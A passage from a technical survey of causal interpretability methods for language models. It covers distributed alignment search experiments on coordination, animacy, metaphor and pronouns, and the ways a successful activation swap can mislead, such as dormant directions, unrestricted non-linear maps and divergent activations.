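A word's meaning also varies with context. "Warm" is literal in "warm coffee" and metaphorical in "warm welcome", so a researcher can't use one label for the word everywhere. The inference datasets mostly avoid this problem by using short sentences and nouns with fixed relations to each other. That makes the experiments cleaner, but the results provide little evidence about words whose meaning shifts.

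### Two uses of "and"

Boguraev and Mahowald studied a distinction that is clearly graded. In 1967, the linguist John Robert Ross proposed that a question word cannot stand for something missing from only one of two phrases joined by "and". His rule explains why "I know what she hates art and loves" sounds wrong. But "I know what she looked down and saw" sounds fine, and many sentences fall in between.

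The human judgements came from a study by Abigail Fergus and colleagues, in which 442 people rated questions with 46 different verb phrases on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers turned the questions into statements that begin with phrases like "I know what" and dropped the cases that didn't fit this format, which left 33 templates.

#### Measuring a graded judgement

To measure how acceptable each template is to a model, they compared versions with "what" and "that". As in other filler-gap sentences, the version with "that" still needs an object, which is likely to begin with "the", while the version with "what" can end. Let $S$ be the surprisal of a continuation, which is the negative logarithm of its probability. The score is

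$$W = \big[S(\text{the} \mid \text{what}) - S(\text{the} \mid \text{that})\big] - \big[S(\text{.} \mid \text{what}) - S(\text{.} \mid \text{that})\big].$$

It is high when changing "that" to "what" makes "the" less expected and a full stop more expected. Some of the ratings and scores were:

| Verb phrase | Human rating (1–7) | GPT-2 score |
|---|---|---|
| looked down and saw | 6.29 | 6.75 |
| went home and got | 6.26 | 4.70 |
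| ran out and got | 5.89 | 2.99 |
| sat back and enjoyed | 5.00 | 5.99 |
| cooked dinner and read | 2.76 | 0.51 |
| read a magazine and enrolled in | 2.11 | 1.97 |
| picked strawberries and wrote | 1.89 | 0.37 |

Across 25 models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters, the correlation between the scores and human ratings ranged from 0.54 to 0.80. The models therefore reproduce much of the variation in people's judgements, as well as the difference between good and bad examples.

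#### Finding the direction

The remaining experiments used three small models: GPT-2, Pythia 410M and Qwen2 0.5B. The researchers first trained one-dimensional DAS on ordinary questions without "and", such as "I saw what she got", then applied the directions it found to the 33 templates. Swaps along these directions had larger effects, measured by the odds score, on templates with higher $W$. This suggests that the models handle the acceptable sentences with their usual filler-gap mechanism, and that something in the unacceptable ones partly blocks it.

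To find what causes the blocking, they chose eight verb phrases that were clearly acceptable by both human and model judgements, and eight that were clearly unacceptable by both. In each of five runs, they trained directions on six phrases from each group and tested them on the other two. The base was an unacceptable sentence, such as "I saw what she baked cookies and won", and the source was an acceptable one. A successful swap made the model predict a full stop instead of "the". They didn't train on the reverse swap, because an unacceptable sentence has no correct continuation to use as a target. As a control, they trained other directions on flipped labels and subtracted the odds scores of these from the original scores.

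The researchers also measured where all 33 templates fell along each direction, including those not used in training. The positions correlated strongly with $W$, so the borderline sentences tended to lie between the two extremes. This is a good test of a graded distinction, because training only on clear cases gives DAS no information about how to order the others.

The swaps had strong effects in GPT-2 from shortly after the first verb, but weak effects in the other two models until the end of the phrase. The early effect in GPT-2 is surprising because whether two actions are connected depends on both of them, and GPT-2 has not yet reached the second verb when it processes "and". Any information in the direction at that point must come from the words up to there.

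#### Projecting unlabelled text

Boguraev and Mahowald then used the direction to look for similar cases in ordinary text:

1. They cut books from Project Gutenberg, a collection of free e-books, into chunks of eight tokens and picked 100,000 at random.
2. They ran each chunk through GPT-2 and recorded the activation after layer 6 at the position where "and" occurs in the templates. Many of the chunks had a different word there.
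3. They calculated how far each activation lay along the direction learned at that site, where the odds score was 5.03 above the control.
4. They did this for the directions from all five runs, put the results on a common scale and averaged them.
5. They read the chunks at each end.

Nobody had labelled the chunks or chosen them for their meaning. Phrases where one action leads to another, such as "crept up and stolen" and "look up and see", were at the acceptable end. Lists, such as "meat and bread" and "books and papers", were at the unacceptable end. The chunks without "and" showed a similar pattern, with words like "to" (as in "we sat down to make") and "for" at the acceptable end, and "or", "nor" and commas at the unacceptable end.

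From this, the researchers hypothesized that "and" has a relational use, which presents two events as connected, and a purely conjunctive use, which only adds one thing to another. Questions like "I know what she looked down and saw" would be possible to the extent that "and" is relational.

Earlier linguists had noticed something similar. Ross suggested that "went to the store and bought" comes from "went to the store to buy" and is not a case of two joined phrases. Susan Schmerling argued against this analysis in 1975. In 2002, Andrew Kehler classified joined verb phrases by how their events relate, and proposed that these questions are possible when one event naturally follows or causes the other, but not when the events are parallel. Boguraev and Mahowald's hypothesis is close to Kehler's, but it attributes the difference to the meaning of "and" itself and treats it as a matter of degree.

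#### A simpler explanation

The researchers stress that their reading of the chunks is qualitative and noisy, and that the direction may track something else, such as whether the first verb has an object. This is a serious possibility, because the first verb has a direct object in all eight unacceptable phrases ("baked cookies", "played soccer", "cooked dinner") and in none of the eight acceptable ones ("looked down", "went home", "drove to the market"). A simple classifier given only standard word vectors for the first verb phrase separated the 16 phrases perfectly.

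The chunks are also inconclusive. Several of the highest-ranked at the acceptable end contain fixed phrases such as "back and forth", "up and down" and "far and wide". These phrases don't connect two events, but many of them follow a verb without an object, as in "pacing back and forth". At the other end, "and" joins nouns in most of the chunks. The contrast may therefore be partly between the kinds of words that come before "and", rather than between two uses of "and" with verbs.

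New sentences could test whether the direction tracks the relation between the events or whether the first verb has an object. In "picked up the phone and ordered", the first verb has an object but the events are connected, while in "sneezed and painted", the first verb has no object and the events are unconnected. If the direction tracks the relation between events, the first phrase should fall nearer the acceptable end than the second, at least after the second verb. Boguraev and Mahowald also suggest testing the hypothesis on people, for example by measuring whether reading one use of "and" makes the same use easier to process next.

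The corpus search is valuable even if the hypothesis is wrong, because it used a direction trained on judgements about whole sentences to suggest a distinction that was not in the training labels.

### Distinctions with no single next word

Punzo and colleagues had no tell-tale word to rely on in their study of animacy, so they averaged over hundreds of nouns. They used gradients to estimate how much each connection matters, then used those estimates to choose which connections to copy between sentences. The connections they found form a circuit that produces the behaviour, but unlike DAS, this method doesn't give a direction whose value changes from animate to inanimate.

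The circuits suggest that early components prepare information about the verb, which later ones turn into a prediction. The two kinds of verb ("examined" and "blinded") already differ clearly in the activations entering the first layer, and that layer's MLP was among the most important components in all four models. The MLPs that most directly raised the scores of animate or inanimate nouns were mostly in later layers.

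The transfer tests show how much these circuits depend on context. The table gives the range of accuracy across the four models:

| Test | Full model | Original circuit |
|---|---|---|
| New sentences, common nouns | 84–92% | 33–95% |
| Original sentences, names | 100% | 69–89% |
| New sentences, names | 84–94% | 5–52% |

The circuits usually still worked when either the sentences or the expected words changed, but failed when both did. When the researchers searched again using names, they found circuits that overlapped with the originals by about 40% to 70%. The study did not test whether the models treat animacy as graded. Linguists often rank humans above animals, and animals above plants and objects, but the experiment compared only nouns for people with nouns for inanimate things.

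In *The Geometry of Metaphor*, Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026) gave seven models a few labelled examples and then had them label a sentence such as "The welcome is warm" as "literal" or "metaphoric". They trained DAS at the sentence's final full stop, with subspaces of 16 or 32 dimensions, and reached IIAs between 0.64 and 0.84.

These scores count only swaps that should flip the answer, so they don't show whether the answer stays the same when it should. In Llama 3.1 8B, a subspace trained on adjectives from eight areas of meaning, such as temperature and taste, scored between 0.50 and 0.97 on new examples from each area. Subspaces trained on a single area scored only 0.31 to 0.65 on that area. The researchers see this as evidence for a general concept of metaphor. The pooled subspace's higher scores could also come from its larger training set, although a control with equal amounts of data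 in Gemma 2 9B gave similar results in six of the eight areas. All eight areas also used the same two answer words, so the subspace might carry the label "metaphoric" rather than the property itself.

A test without those words helps to separate these possibilities. Li and colleagues asked the models to explain what an adjective meant, and at every generated word they pushed the activation within the subspace towards its average for literal or metaphorical sentences. For "icy pavement", the intervention changed Llama 3.1 8B's explanation from "extremely cold and slippery" to "extremely cold and unfriendly". This is hard to explain if the subspace carries only a label. However, even though the researchers had amplified the intervention fivefold, another language model judged that it changed explanations from literal to metaphorical in only 12% to 47% of cases, and from metaphorical to literal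 in 9% to 19%. The subspace therefore has some influence on how the models interpret words, but most of its measured effect is on the labelling task.

For word sense, a model's word choices can be compared with people's. *Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces* (2026) divides a word's contribution to the model's output into several senses and amplifies one of them. The method was tested on finding substitutes for a word in context. For "article", people had suggested "story", "piece", "report" and "item". Amplifying the right sense raised the probability of the human suggestions, while amplifying randomly chosen senses had almost no effect. This is not an interchange intervention, because it changes the strength of a component and does not copy a value from another sentence. But scoring a set of suitable words, as in the animacy study, would also work for interchange interventions.

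### When context and habit disagree

The pronoun for a particular person depends on what the text has already said about them. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, by Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, uses short passages in which several cues compete. In one passage, a technician "thought that they had been having a bad day", then a customer "felt energetic; she had slept deeply", and finally the technician "said that ___ had completed the repair".

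The correct pronoun is "they", which the passage has already used for the technician. A model that repeated the most recent pronoun would choose "she", and one that followed the stereotype for technicians would choose "he". The passage is designed so that each explanation of the model's choice implies a different next word, because differences in meaning rarely lead to different next words on their own. People find the passages easy, but earlier research found that adding one sentence about another person lowered models' accuracy by 34%.

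The researchers used Boundless DAS to search six models with 1 to 13 billion parameters for a subspace corresponding to each cue. They made three sets of swaps, each designed to separate one cue from the other two. When each subspace was tested on the set designed for its cue, IIA was between 0.52 and 0.93 for the stated pronoun, between 0.70 and 0.89 for the most recent pronoun, and between 0.38 and 0.95 for the stereotype. Choosing among the three pronouns at random would match the prediction a third of the time, so the scores at the lower end are weak evidence.

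They also tested each trained subspace on the other sets. The subspace for the most recent pronoun behaved differently from the others. In Gemma 2 9B, for example, it scored 0.99 on its own set and 0.12 and 0.00 on the other two. But the subspaces for the stated pronoun and the stereotype tended to succeed and fail on the same sets, so the experiments distinguished two subspaces more clearly than three.

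Two further experiments used other causal methods. In one, Trinley and colleagues copied whole activations between passages and fitted a formula that predicts the probability of each pronoun from a weighted combination of the three cues. They report that the predicted probabilities were 91% to 99.5% similar to the models' actual probabilities. This measure is lenient, since a formula with only the stated pronoun still scored between 70% and 98%. In most models, the other two cues alone predicted the probabilities almost as well as all three.

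In the other experiment, they searched for attention heads that copy a person's pronoun along with their occupation, and set those heads' outputs to zero. Removing 11 such heads lowered OLMo 2 1B's accuracy from 94% to 16%, while removing 11 random heads lowered it by only 7 points. Llama 3.1 8B showed no such difference. The researchers suggest that the stated pronoun and the stereotype both depend on these heads, because both attach a pronoun to an occupation. This would explain why the pronoun and stereotype subspaces overlap. It also means that a swap meant to transfer what the passage says about the technician may also transfer the stereotype.

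## When a successful swap misleads

The experiments described so far treat a successful swap as evidence that a region carries a distinction. This inference assumes that the swap changes the answer through the pathway the model normally uses, that the method would have failed if the hypothesis were false, and that the altered activation resembles what the model produces on its own. For each assumption, researchers have found cases where it fails even though the swaps give the predicted answers.

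### Directions that have an effect only when swapped

For a swap along a direction to work, the direction's value must differ between the base and the source, and changing it must affect the output. A direction that the model uses to carry animacy has both properties. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a direction can also get each property from a different component:

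- a *disconnected* component, which varies with the input but has no effect on the output;
- a *dormant* component, which could affect the output but has nearly the same value on all ordinary inputs.

Suppose that the activation at a site has two numbers. The first is +1 in animate contexts and −1 in inanimate ones, but no later computation reads it. The second is always 0, although later layers would respond if it changed. The model predicts an animate noun when

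$$c + 3h_2 > 0,$$

where $h_2$ is the second number and $c$ is +1 in animate contexts and −1 in inanimate ones. The value of $c$ reaches the output by a route that bypasses the site, so the site plays no part in the model's ordinary choice.

Now take an inanimate base, (−1, 0), and an animate source, (1, 0), and swap along the direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The coordinates along $v$ are $-1/\sqrt{2}$ and $1/\sqrt{2}$, so the swap moves the base by $\sqrt{2}$ along $v$:

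$$h' = (-1, 0) + \sqrt{2} \times \frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 1).$$

The second number is now 1, so the sum is −1 + 3 = 2 and the model predicts an animate noun. A swap in the other direction gives (0, −1) and a sum of −2, which also matches the hypothesis, so IIA is 100%. Yet copying either number alone, or the whole activation, would not change the model's prediction.

In general, let $v = (d + e)/\sqrt{2}$, where $d$ is a disconnected direction and $e$ is a dormant one at right angles to it. The swap then gives

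$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(d \cdot h_{\text{source}} - d \cdot h_{\text{base}})\,(d + e).$$

The difference along $d$ sets the size of the change, and the change along $e$ affects the output. DAS can easily find such directions, because its loss depends only on the output.

#### Name order in GPT-2 Small

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect inside an MLP. In GPT-2 Small, an MLP expands a vector of 768 numbers into 3,072 hidden units, then multiplies them by a matrix to get back to 768. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden units therefore have no effect on the MLP's output. These dimensions form the matrix's *null space*, and the directions at right angles to them form its *row space*.

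The task was to complete sentences like "Mary and John went shopping, and John gave some milk to". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to copy the other name, "Mary". The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute little.

The researchers used DAS to find one direction for name order among this MLP's hidden units and another in the residual stream after layer 8. Swapping name order should make the model prefer the wrong name, so they measured how much of the right name's logit lead over the wrong name the swap removed. A figure above 100% means that, on average, the model came to prefer the wrong name.

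| What the swap copies | Lead removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: row-space part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP: all hidden units | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream: learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: row-space part of that direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream: whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP results resemble the two-number example. The learned direction had a sizeable effect, but most of it disappeared without the null-space part, and copying all the hidden units slightly strengthened the right answer. In the residual stream, all three swaps had similar effects. (No direction there is invisible to every later component, so the researchers counted as row space whatever the three main name-copying heads read.)

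The test sentences had different names, objects and templates from the training sentences. A direction can therefore pass a transfer test and still work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They expect such directions in most MLPs that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream. The MLP's input carries the distinction, so the hidden units vary with that distinction, and some combination of those units can write almost anything back to the residual stream.

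They found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model. A swap along one learned direction could make it complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", but the swap no longer worked once they removed the direction's null-space part. This may explain why editing an MLP's weights can change a fact even when the edited layer doesn't seem to store it.

#### The reply

Makelov and colleagues call this effect an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject that description. They argue that removing the null-space part is a poor test, because a correct direction can also fail it.

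Their example is a three-unit network built by Makelov and colleagues. An input $x$ produces the hidden activation $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The third unit carries the input to the output, so (0, 0, 1) is clearly the right direction. But its row-space part is only (0, 0.4, 0.2). With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, a swap along the full direction raises the output to 5, while a swap along the row-space part raises it only to 1.8, so the correct direction loses 80% of its effect.

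This network is too small for the test to be informative. By the same calculation, the misleading direction, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, loses 60% of its effect. If the experimenter first rescales the row-space part to length one, as Makelov and colleagues' code does, neither direction loses anything, because the network's output depends on a single direction. Wu and colleagues are still right in general that a direction that a model uses may well have a large null-space part, because ordinary inputs need not vary only in the row space.

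They also question the evidence from GPT-2. They consider the search a failure because the MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers. The other measure can be high even when the probabilities barely change. If the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025 and the other name has the rest, the swap has removed about half of the lead without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure because several components usually share a job, and three with effects this large would together change the answer. In the experiments on facts, each direction came from a single pair of prompts. Wu and colleagues point out that this tests only whether a swap can produce the source's answer, and that the direction would probably fail on other facts.

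The disagreement is partly about what counts as a mechanism. In the two-number example, we could say that $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ both carry animacy and that their effects normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues accept that the MLP could work this way, but find it unlikely that every MLP along the path would contain such a pair, especially since an MLP with random weights also contains one. Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported case as an interesting discovery about the network's causal structure.

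Makelov and colleagues' caution seems right when the goal is to locate a meaning that the model uses. If swapping one direction has an effect but swapping the whole activation has none, the first swap shows a way to control the model, which need not be the way it normally works. The two groups agree that the residual stream is a better site than the MLP. Wu and colleagues' own DAS direction for name order reached an IIA of 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP.

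### Maps that can fit any hypothesis

The theory of causal abstraction allows much more than the rotations used in DAS. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues define subspace swaps for any reversible change of coordinates, called an *alignment map* and written $\phi$. After a swap in the new coordinates, the inverse $\phi^{-1}$ turns the result back into an activation. A non-linear map can bend the space of activations as well as rotate it.

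Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if $\phi$ can be any reversible map, every high-level model of a task is an abstraction of every network that performs it. The proof covers all swaps that use values from real inputs, and it makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
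- At every layer, some activation would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to give every high-level variable its own place.
- The network solves the task.

These assumptions exclude few cases of interest. The researchers show, for instance, that if we ignore rounding, the second holds with probability one for transformers with random weights.

The theorem holds because an activation that identifies its input contains everything needed to work out any variable. The map can put this information into separate coordinates. After a swap, its inverse $\phi^{-1}$ can work like a lookup table that turns each new combination of coordinates into an activation that produces the required output. Two incompatible accounts of how a network solves a task would both get a perfect IIA.

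#### How well non-linear maps scored

The researchers then trained non-linear maps using a type of neural network that is always reversible. On the matching-objects task from the original DAS experiments, rotations worked much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network held its variables. With a non-linear map, the scores were close to perfect in every layer, so this evidence about location disappeared. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the same point about the theory, that agreement under interventions does not show where the network represents each variable.

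Non-linear maps also succeeded on networks that could not do the task, a case the theorem doesn't cover. On an untrained network for matching objects, IIA exceeded 80%. The researchers tested language models on the task with two names, using a high-level model whose one variable records whether the first or second name is repeated. Pythia models with 31 and 70 million parameters never learned this task, but non-linear maps could align them with the high-level model. Untrained models of every size tested, up to 410 million parameters, reached 100% IIA.

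The largest model began to solve the task only at about training step 3,000. A non-linear map with eight layers scored nearly 100% throughout training, while the scores of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

The one exception was on the matching task, where the hypothesis that the network stores the first object's identity scored about 50% with every kind of map. The researchers attribute this to the limited capacity of their non-linear map, because other tests suggested the information was present.

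The dilemma in the paper's title is that an unrestricted map makes success meaningless, while any restriction needs a justification. Researchers have proposed several.

#### Allow only linear maps

The most common response is to allow only rotations or other linear maps, which cannot act as general lookup tables. Muratore and Mathis (2026) give this reason for using linear maps in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*. But a search limited to linear maps will miss or distort a variable that the network stores non-linearly.

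The clearest example of such a variable comes from small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences. These networks mark an item's position by the size of a vector instead of its direction, so items at different positions share directions. Swapping a subspace would therefore transfer several items at once.

The evidence from language models is weaker. Some models represent numbers along a helix when they add. A helix is curved, but it fits inside a flat subspace of a few dimensions, which DAS could copy whole. The helix is therefore evidence against searching for a single direction, but not against linear maps. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) write in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that they know of no causal variable in a pretrained language model that requires a non-linear map.

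A network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello first appeared to represent the board non-linearly, because linear probes did poorly at telling black discs from white ones. The probes did well once the discs were labelled "mine" and "yours" instead. A failed linear search may therefore mean that the researcher has chosen the wrong variable.

Linear maps seem a reasonable default for language models, but they do not rule out false positives. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a linear map can join two real but unrelated directions. For example, one false hypothesis is that a subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural, so that "The man next to the counter" takes "is" and "The woman next to the counter" takes "are". An activation might have one coordinate for gender (−3 for "man", 3 for "woman") and another for number (−1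 for singular, 1 for plural), with the model predicting "are" when the number coordinate is positive.

If the base is "man", at (−3, −1), and the source is "woman", at (3, −1), a swap along $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ produces (0, 2). The number coordinate becomes positive, so the model predicts "are", which matches the hypothesis. But the difference in gender determined how much the number coordinate changed, even though the model never uses gender to choose the verb.

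In this case, the model's ordinary answers would reveal the mistake, because the model predicts "is" after both sentences. A successful swap is more likely to mislead when a false hypothesis also predicts the ordinary answers correctly.

This problem resembles the one Makelov and colleagues found, but here the direction that affects the output is active on ordinary inputs, so a search for dormant directions would miss it. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such features in grammatical agreement and two-digit addition by using DAS with linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations. A rotation reads and writes along the same direction, which limits how strongly one coordinate can affect another, whereas a general linear map can read along one direction and write along another with any strength.

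#### Require the map to work on new inputs

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a limited number of examples. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained a non-linear map on one set of names and tested it on another, IIA was low, apparently because the map had learned facts about particular names. Geiger, Harding and Icard also argue that the question of which maps to allow is best studied together with generalisation and prediction.

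This requirement doesn't specify how different the new inputs must be. The non-linear maps worked on unseen examples that contained names used in their training, even when the language model itself was untrained, so an ordinary held-out test set is too easy. The maps failed on new names, but the MLP direction in GPT-2 kept its effect with new names and templates. Stricter tests, such as transfer between constructions, give stronger evidence but may reject a real variable that the model represents differently in different contexts.

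#### Let linguistic theory choose the hypotheses

In *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Salhan and Voudouris propose restricting alignment maps to subspaces consistent with known linguistic rules. In Turkish, for example, the suffix "-da" becomes "-ta" after "kitap" (book), because its consonant adapts to the one before it. If a model represents this rule, turning the corresponding feature on or off should change the suffix. They also propose testing whether such features are necessary and sufficient, and measuring how localised they are.

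This would discourage researchers from trying arbitrary hypotheses until one fits. On its own, though, it doesn't solve the problem of flexible maps, because the theorem applies to every high-level model, including those that linguists favour. The proposal also has no experimental results so far. It would limit researchers to distinctions that linguistic theory already describes, so they could not discover categories in the network that linguists have not yet identified.

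### Activations the model never produces

In the two-number example, ordinary inputs produced only (1, 0) and (−1, 0), but the swap created (0, 1). Any swap of part of an activation can create an activation that ordinary inputs don't produce, because it combines parts of activations from two inputs. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call such activations *divergent* in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*.

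They give a simple geometric proof that divergence is hard to avoid. Suppose the activations for a category fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. If the source is at $(r, 0)$ and the base is at $(0, r)$, copying the source's first coordinate into the base produces $(r, r)$, which lies outside the disc, $r\sqrt{2}$ from its centre. If an experimenter tries every possible swap, some will produce activations outside the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the coordinates.

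The researchers also measured divergence in three kinds of experiment. One added the average difference between two groups of activations, one replaced activations with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites activations as sums of a few features), and one used Boundless DAS. In all three, the altered activations differed more from natural ones than samples of natural activations differed from each other.

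#### When divergence matters

Divergence is harmless to a claim about the output if the unusual part of the activation has no effect on later computation. It is also harmless if later layers respond only to whether a number is positive and the swap changes its size but not its sign. Such divergence can still mislead a researcher who wants to know what the components between the swap and the output are doing.

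It is a more serious problem if the altered activation switches on a part of the network that is normally inactive. Grant and colleagues built a small network to show how this can happen. One of its units is active only when

$$h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4 > 0,$$

which is false for every natural activation in the example. To turn class B into class A, they added the average difference between the classes. This moved one class-B activation from (0, 0, 1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), where the sum is 0.5, and the newly active unit changed the answer to A. The result was the predicted one, but natural members of class A never use that unit. When the researchers moved the altered activation back into the region between natural class-A activations, the answer no longer changed.

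An unnatural activation can also cause errors that appear only in other contexts. In an extended version of the network, the same intervention produced the predicted answer in some contexts and a third, unrelated answer in others. No experiment can test every context, so the researchers recommend reporting how far the activations diverge from natural ones and repeating the swaps in varied contexts.

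#### Keeping swaps close to natural activations

Grant and colleagues' remedy is to train the alignment map to produce more natural activations. Suppose a swap should give an activation with an animate noun and past tense. They collect natural activations that already have both values and average them to get a target, $h^*$. They then penalise the altered activation $h'$ for its distance from the target:

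$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DAS}} + \epsilon \left( \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert h' - h^* \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2} \cos(h', h^*) \right).$$

The number $\epsilon$ sets the strength of the penalty, and the cosine term lowers the loss as the direction of $h'$ gets closer to that of $h^*$. In a repeat of the Boundless DAS experiment on Alpaca, small values of $\epsilon$ reduced divergence without lowering IIA.

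The researchers tested a variant on artificial data with ten classes, applying the penalty only within the learned subspaces and leaving out the DAS loss. Divergence along the relevant dimensions, measured by how far one set of points must move to match another, fell from 0.032 to 0.007. IIA was above 99% with either loss, so it did not reflect this difference. The new loss did better when they trained on one group of classes and tested on another. Across these runs, divergence in training explained 73% of the variation in IIA on the new classes.

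This result is promising, but it comes only from artificial data. Less divergence makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out, and the researchers have no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless divergence. The method also needs natural examples of every combination of values that a swap should create, and labels to find them.

It is easier to detect divergence than to prevent it. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, records the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of natural activations. It then measures how unusual an altered activation $a$ is by its Mahalanobis distance:

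$$D = \sqrt{(a - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a - \mu)}.$$

This is the distance from the mean, adjusted for how much natural activations vary in each direction. By default, the library flags activations with a distance above 2. It treats a flagged activation as harmful if the swap's effect is at least 10% of the original difference in output.

These thresholds are best judged against the distances of natural activations that were not used to estimate $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, because even natural activations would typically have a distance of about 28 if they followed a normal distribution in 768 dimensions. A large effect also doesn't prove that a flagged activation used an abnormal pathway. A parasite feature may go unflagged because it moves the activation along directions in which ordinary inputs vary.

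### Checks on a successful swap

When swaps work on only some inputs, splitting the inputs may show where the hypothesis holds. The following checks are useful even when every swap succeeds.

| Possible problem | Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The direction combines a disconnected component with a dormant one | Swap the whole activation; in an MLP, also swap the row-space part alone; repeat the search in the residual stream | Only the learned direction has an effect |
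| The direction joins two unrelated distinctions | Run the same search for a relation that the model does not follow, such as gender determining the verb's number | The false hypothesis also succeeds |
| The map is flexible enough to fit any hypothesis | Use the same kind of map on an untrained network; compare it with a linear map; test new words and constructions | The untrained network scores well, or the score collapses on new inputs |
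| A linear map misses a non-linear variable | Try more dimensions and other definitions of the variable, then a small non-linear map with the same controls | The non-linear map succeeds on new inputs, and only in the trained network |
| The swap creates an unnatural activation | Compare its distance from natural activations with theirs from each other; look for units that only the swap activates; repeat the swap in other contexts | The effect disappears when the activation is moved back towards natural ones, or changes with the context |

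## What the labels supply, and what "unsupervised" can mean

DAS requires labelled inputs, a high-level model and a predicted answer for every swap. Some methods need only one or two of these, and "unsupervised" usually means that a method does without some of them.

### Six kinds of supervision

To locate the noun relation in inferences like the one from "rose" to "flower", a researcher might supply:

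- *category labels*, such as "narrower" for the inference from "dog" to "animal";
- *matched pairs*, in which the base and source differ in the noun relation but agree in negation, or the reverse;
- *an executable high-level model*, here the formula that computes the answer from the noun relation and negation;
- *the expected output of each swap*, e.g. "follows" after one particular swap;
- *the possible answers*, "follows" and "does not follow", without saying which is right for which input;
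- *the site*, such as the second noun after layer 6.

Category labels and a high-level model together determine the expected output of every swap, but a person could also write down those outputs directly. Muratore and Mathis point out that IIA compares only outputs, so the high-level model is needed only to compute the expected ones. Their method, Programmable Semantic Interventions (PSI), replaces the high-level model with a list of possible answers.

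The table also includes three other approaches. DISCOVER, from McCoy, Soulos and colleagues' *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), assumes that activations combine words with their positions in a structure. Sparse autoencoders rewrite activations as sums of a few features, and sparse *shift* autoencoders do the same for differences between the activations of two inputs. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) learns a high-level model from causal relations inside the network, using an assumption about "anchor" variables.

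| Method | Category labels | Matched pairs | High-level model | Expected outputs | Possible answers | Site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | yes | no | no | no | no | yes |
| DAS, Boundless DAS | yes | yes | yes | from the high-level model | from the high-level model | yes |
| HyperDAS | yes | yes | yes | from the high-level model | from the high-level model | layer only |
| PSI | no | random pairs | no | from the network | yes | yes |
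| DISCOVER | role of each word | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Sparse autoencoder | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Sparse shift autoencoder | no | pairs with unlabelled differences | no | no | no | yes |
| *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* | no | no | no | no | no | units to study |

McCoy and colleagues point out that even the methods that need no labels depend on a choice of what to study, such as neurons or directions.

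### Naming the answers without saying which is right

In PSI, the researcher writes an *outcome library* and a *transport rule*. The library lists the possible answers to each prompt, one for each value of the variable. Suppose a prompt contains the question "Coconuts are brown. What color are coconuts?" and four colours labelled X, C, P and A, with brown second. If the variable is the position of the correct option, the library is (X, C, P, A), with no record that C is correct.

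The model's own probabilities supply the rest. If $p_i$ is the probability it gives to the $i$-th label, PSI computes

$$Z = \sum_i p_i, \qquad q_i = \frac{p_i}{Z}.$$

The *mass* $Z$ is the total probability of the listed answers, and the *reading* $q$ is how that probability divides among them. If the model gives C a probability of 0.70 and the other three answers 0.05 each, the mass is 0.85 and the reading is about (0.06, 0.82, 0.06, 0.06).

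The transport rule specifies what the reading should be after a swap. The simplest rule copies the source's reading, so the target is $\tau = q(\text{source})$. For example, if the source's labels are K, B, Q and D and the model strongly favours the fourth, then after the swap it should favour the fourth label of the *base*, which is A. In RAVEL, where a prompt asks about one attribute of a city, the rule copies the source's reading if the prompt asks about the attribute being swapped, and otherwise keeps the base's reading.

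PSI pairs prompts at random, swaps a subspace as DAS does, and adjusts the subspace to minimise the cross-entropy between the target and the new probabilities. If $q'$ and $Z'$ are the reading and mass after the swap, the loss for one pair is

$$-\sum_i \tau_i \log p'_i = H(\tau) + \mathrm{KL}(\tau \,\|\, q') - \log Z'.$$

The entropy $H(\tau)$ doesn't depend on the subspace. The KL divergence measures how far the new reading is from the target, and the last term penalises probability on unlisted answers. Muratore and Mathis drop that term in most experiments but keep it for addition, where an answer can span several tokens.

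#### Results on MIB

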